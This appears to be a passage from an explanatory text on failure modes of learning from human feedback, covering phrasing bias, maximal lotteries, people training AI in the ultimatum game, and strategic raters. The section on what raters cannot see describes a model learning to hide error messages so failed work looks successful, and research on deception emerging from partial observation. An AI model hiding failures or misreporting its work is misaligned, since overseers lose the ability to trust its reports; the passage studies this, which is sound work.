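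Even comparisons between two answers can mislead some training methods. Inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the range of people's tastes, uses the probability that the language model gives to an answer as its score. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer one idea to another, and there are 10 ways to phrase the first and m ways to phrase the second. With enough data, the model expresses the first idea with probability

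15 / (15 + m)

This is 60 per cent when m is 10, as it should be, but only 13 per cent when m is 100. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers, because long answers can be phrased in many more ways.

When raters disagree, adding a third answer can also change which of the other two a model learns to give. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) treats standard RLHF as favouring the answer that wins the largest share of its comparisons. Suppose five raters compare every pair of three answers. Three raters rank them B, R, G from best to worst, and two rank them R, G, B. B beats R by three votes to two, but R wins seven of its ten comparisons and B wins only six, so the model learns to give R. Without G, it would have learned to give B. This happens even though no rater changes their mind about B and R, and every comparison involves only two answers.

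### What the rater cannot see

Raters may also see both answers but not everything that matters about them. Suppose a model tries twice to install a program and fails both times, showing the error message the first time and hiding it the second. A rater who sees only the screen will probably prefer the second attempt, because it appears to have worked. A learner that assumes the rater knew both attempts failed will learn to favor hiding errors.

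The learner has the right list of options here but grounds them incorrectly, because it takes each option to stand for what the model did, while the rater was judging what the model seemed to have done. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) formally models such raters and proves that their feedback can lead to failures, including deceptive behaviour. It also cites experiments from the same year in which deception emerged when evaluators saw only part of what happened or had little time.

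### People who know they are training an AI

People may choose differently when they know their choices will train an AI. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. After a rejection, neither player gets anything. Participants responded to offers of $1 to $6, and the researchers told some of them that their responses would train an AI they would encounter in a later session.

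In the first experiment, the 110 people training an AI were more likely than the 103 in the control group to reject offers of $3 or less. The second experiment added a group of 107 people who knew that only others would meet the AI they trained. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group, and about as many as people who expected to meet the AI themselves. TRIADS, an institute at Washington University in St. Louis that helped fund the work, describes similar results when participants believed that nobody in the study would meet the AI.

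In Treiman, Ho and Kool's *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), people who had trained an AI still behaved differently when they played again after learning that their responses would no longer train one. A designer therefore can't assume that someone who has stopped teaching will go back to acting literally.

These people may not have been teaching deliberately. In a WashU news article, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool cautions that they may not have been thinking about future consequences. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) found some support for this in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* Participants rejected unfair offers even though they could have earned more, both immediately and later, by accepting them. In the 2023 experiments, those training an AI also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, so feeling watched may have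 influenced their choices.

A literal learner would overestimate how much money these people normally give up for fairness, while a pragmatic one might mistake a gut reaction for an attempt to teach. However, the stakes were only a few cents, and the participants weren't rating a language model's answers.

### Raters who want different things

Raters with different tastes who train the same model have a reason to mislead it, unlike the teacher in an assistance game, who shares a reward with the learner. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when each rater wants the model to suit them.

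In one of their examples, the first rater cares about only one feature of an answer, which we can call detail, and the second about only another, which we can call humour. A balanced answer scores 0.5 on both, while a dry one scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on humour. A learner that maximises the raters' total reward picks the balanced answer. But if the first rater pretends to dislike humour as much as they like detail, the balanced answer appears to be worth 0 to them, and the learner picks the dry one. The first rater then gets 0.25 more and the second 0.5 less.

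A single dishonest rater can do far more damage by faking a strong preference for a feature nobody cares about. If an answer that slightly pleases this rater also has a lot of that feature, the learner may choose it even though it is almost worthless to everyone.

A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting what they want. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof method with k raters can guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible average reward. The proof relies on a voting theorem, which implies that if at least three outcomes can win, a fixed rule under which no voter gains by lying must let one voter decide. With ten raters, such a method could satisfy only one of them.

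One proposed method accepts a little dishonesty from raters in exchange for much better results. It estimates how much each rater values each feature, takes the median across raters, and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. Suppose three raters give a feature weights of 1, 2 and 3. If the third instead claims a weight of 30, the average rises from 2 to 11, but the median stays at 2.

Raters can gain less by lying as each of them makes more comparisons, and with enough raters and comparisons the model approaches the best one for the group. But the guarantee requires that the model can adjust every feature independently. The two answers above don't meet this condition, because more detail came with less humour. These results are mathematical, and the researchers did not test the method on raters.

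A cooperative rater can exaggerate too, to make a lesson clearer. Suppose one answer is better by 0.5 and β is 1. A literal rater picks it 62 per cent of the time. An exaggerating rater might pick it 95 per cent of the time, and the learner would then infer a gap of 2.9, almost six times the real one. With one rater, exaggerating every gap by the same factor leaves the order of the answers unchanged. With several raters, a learner that adds up the rewards it infers from each gives the exaggerator more influence, whether they meant to help or to get their own way.
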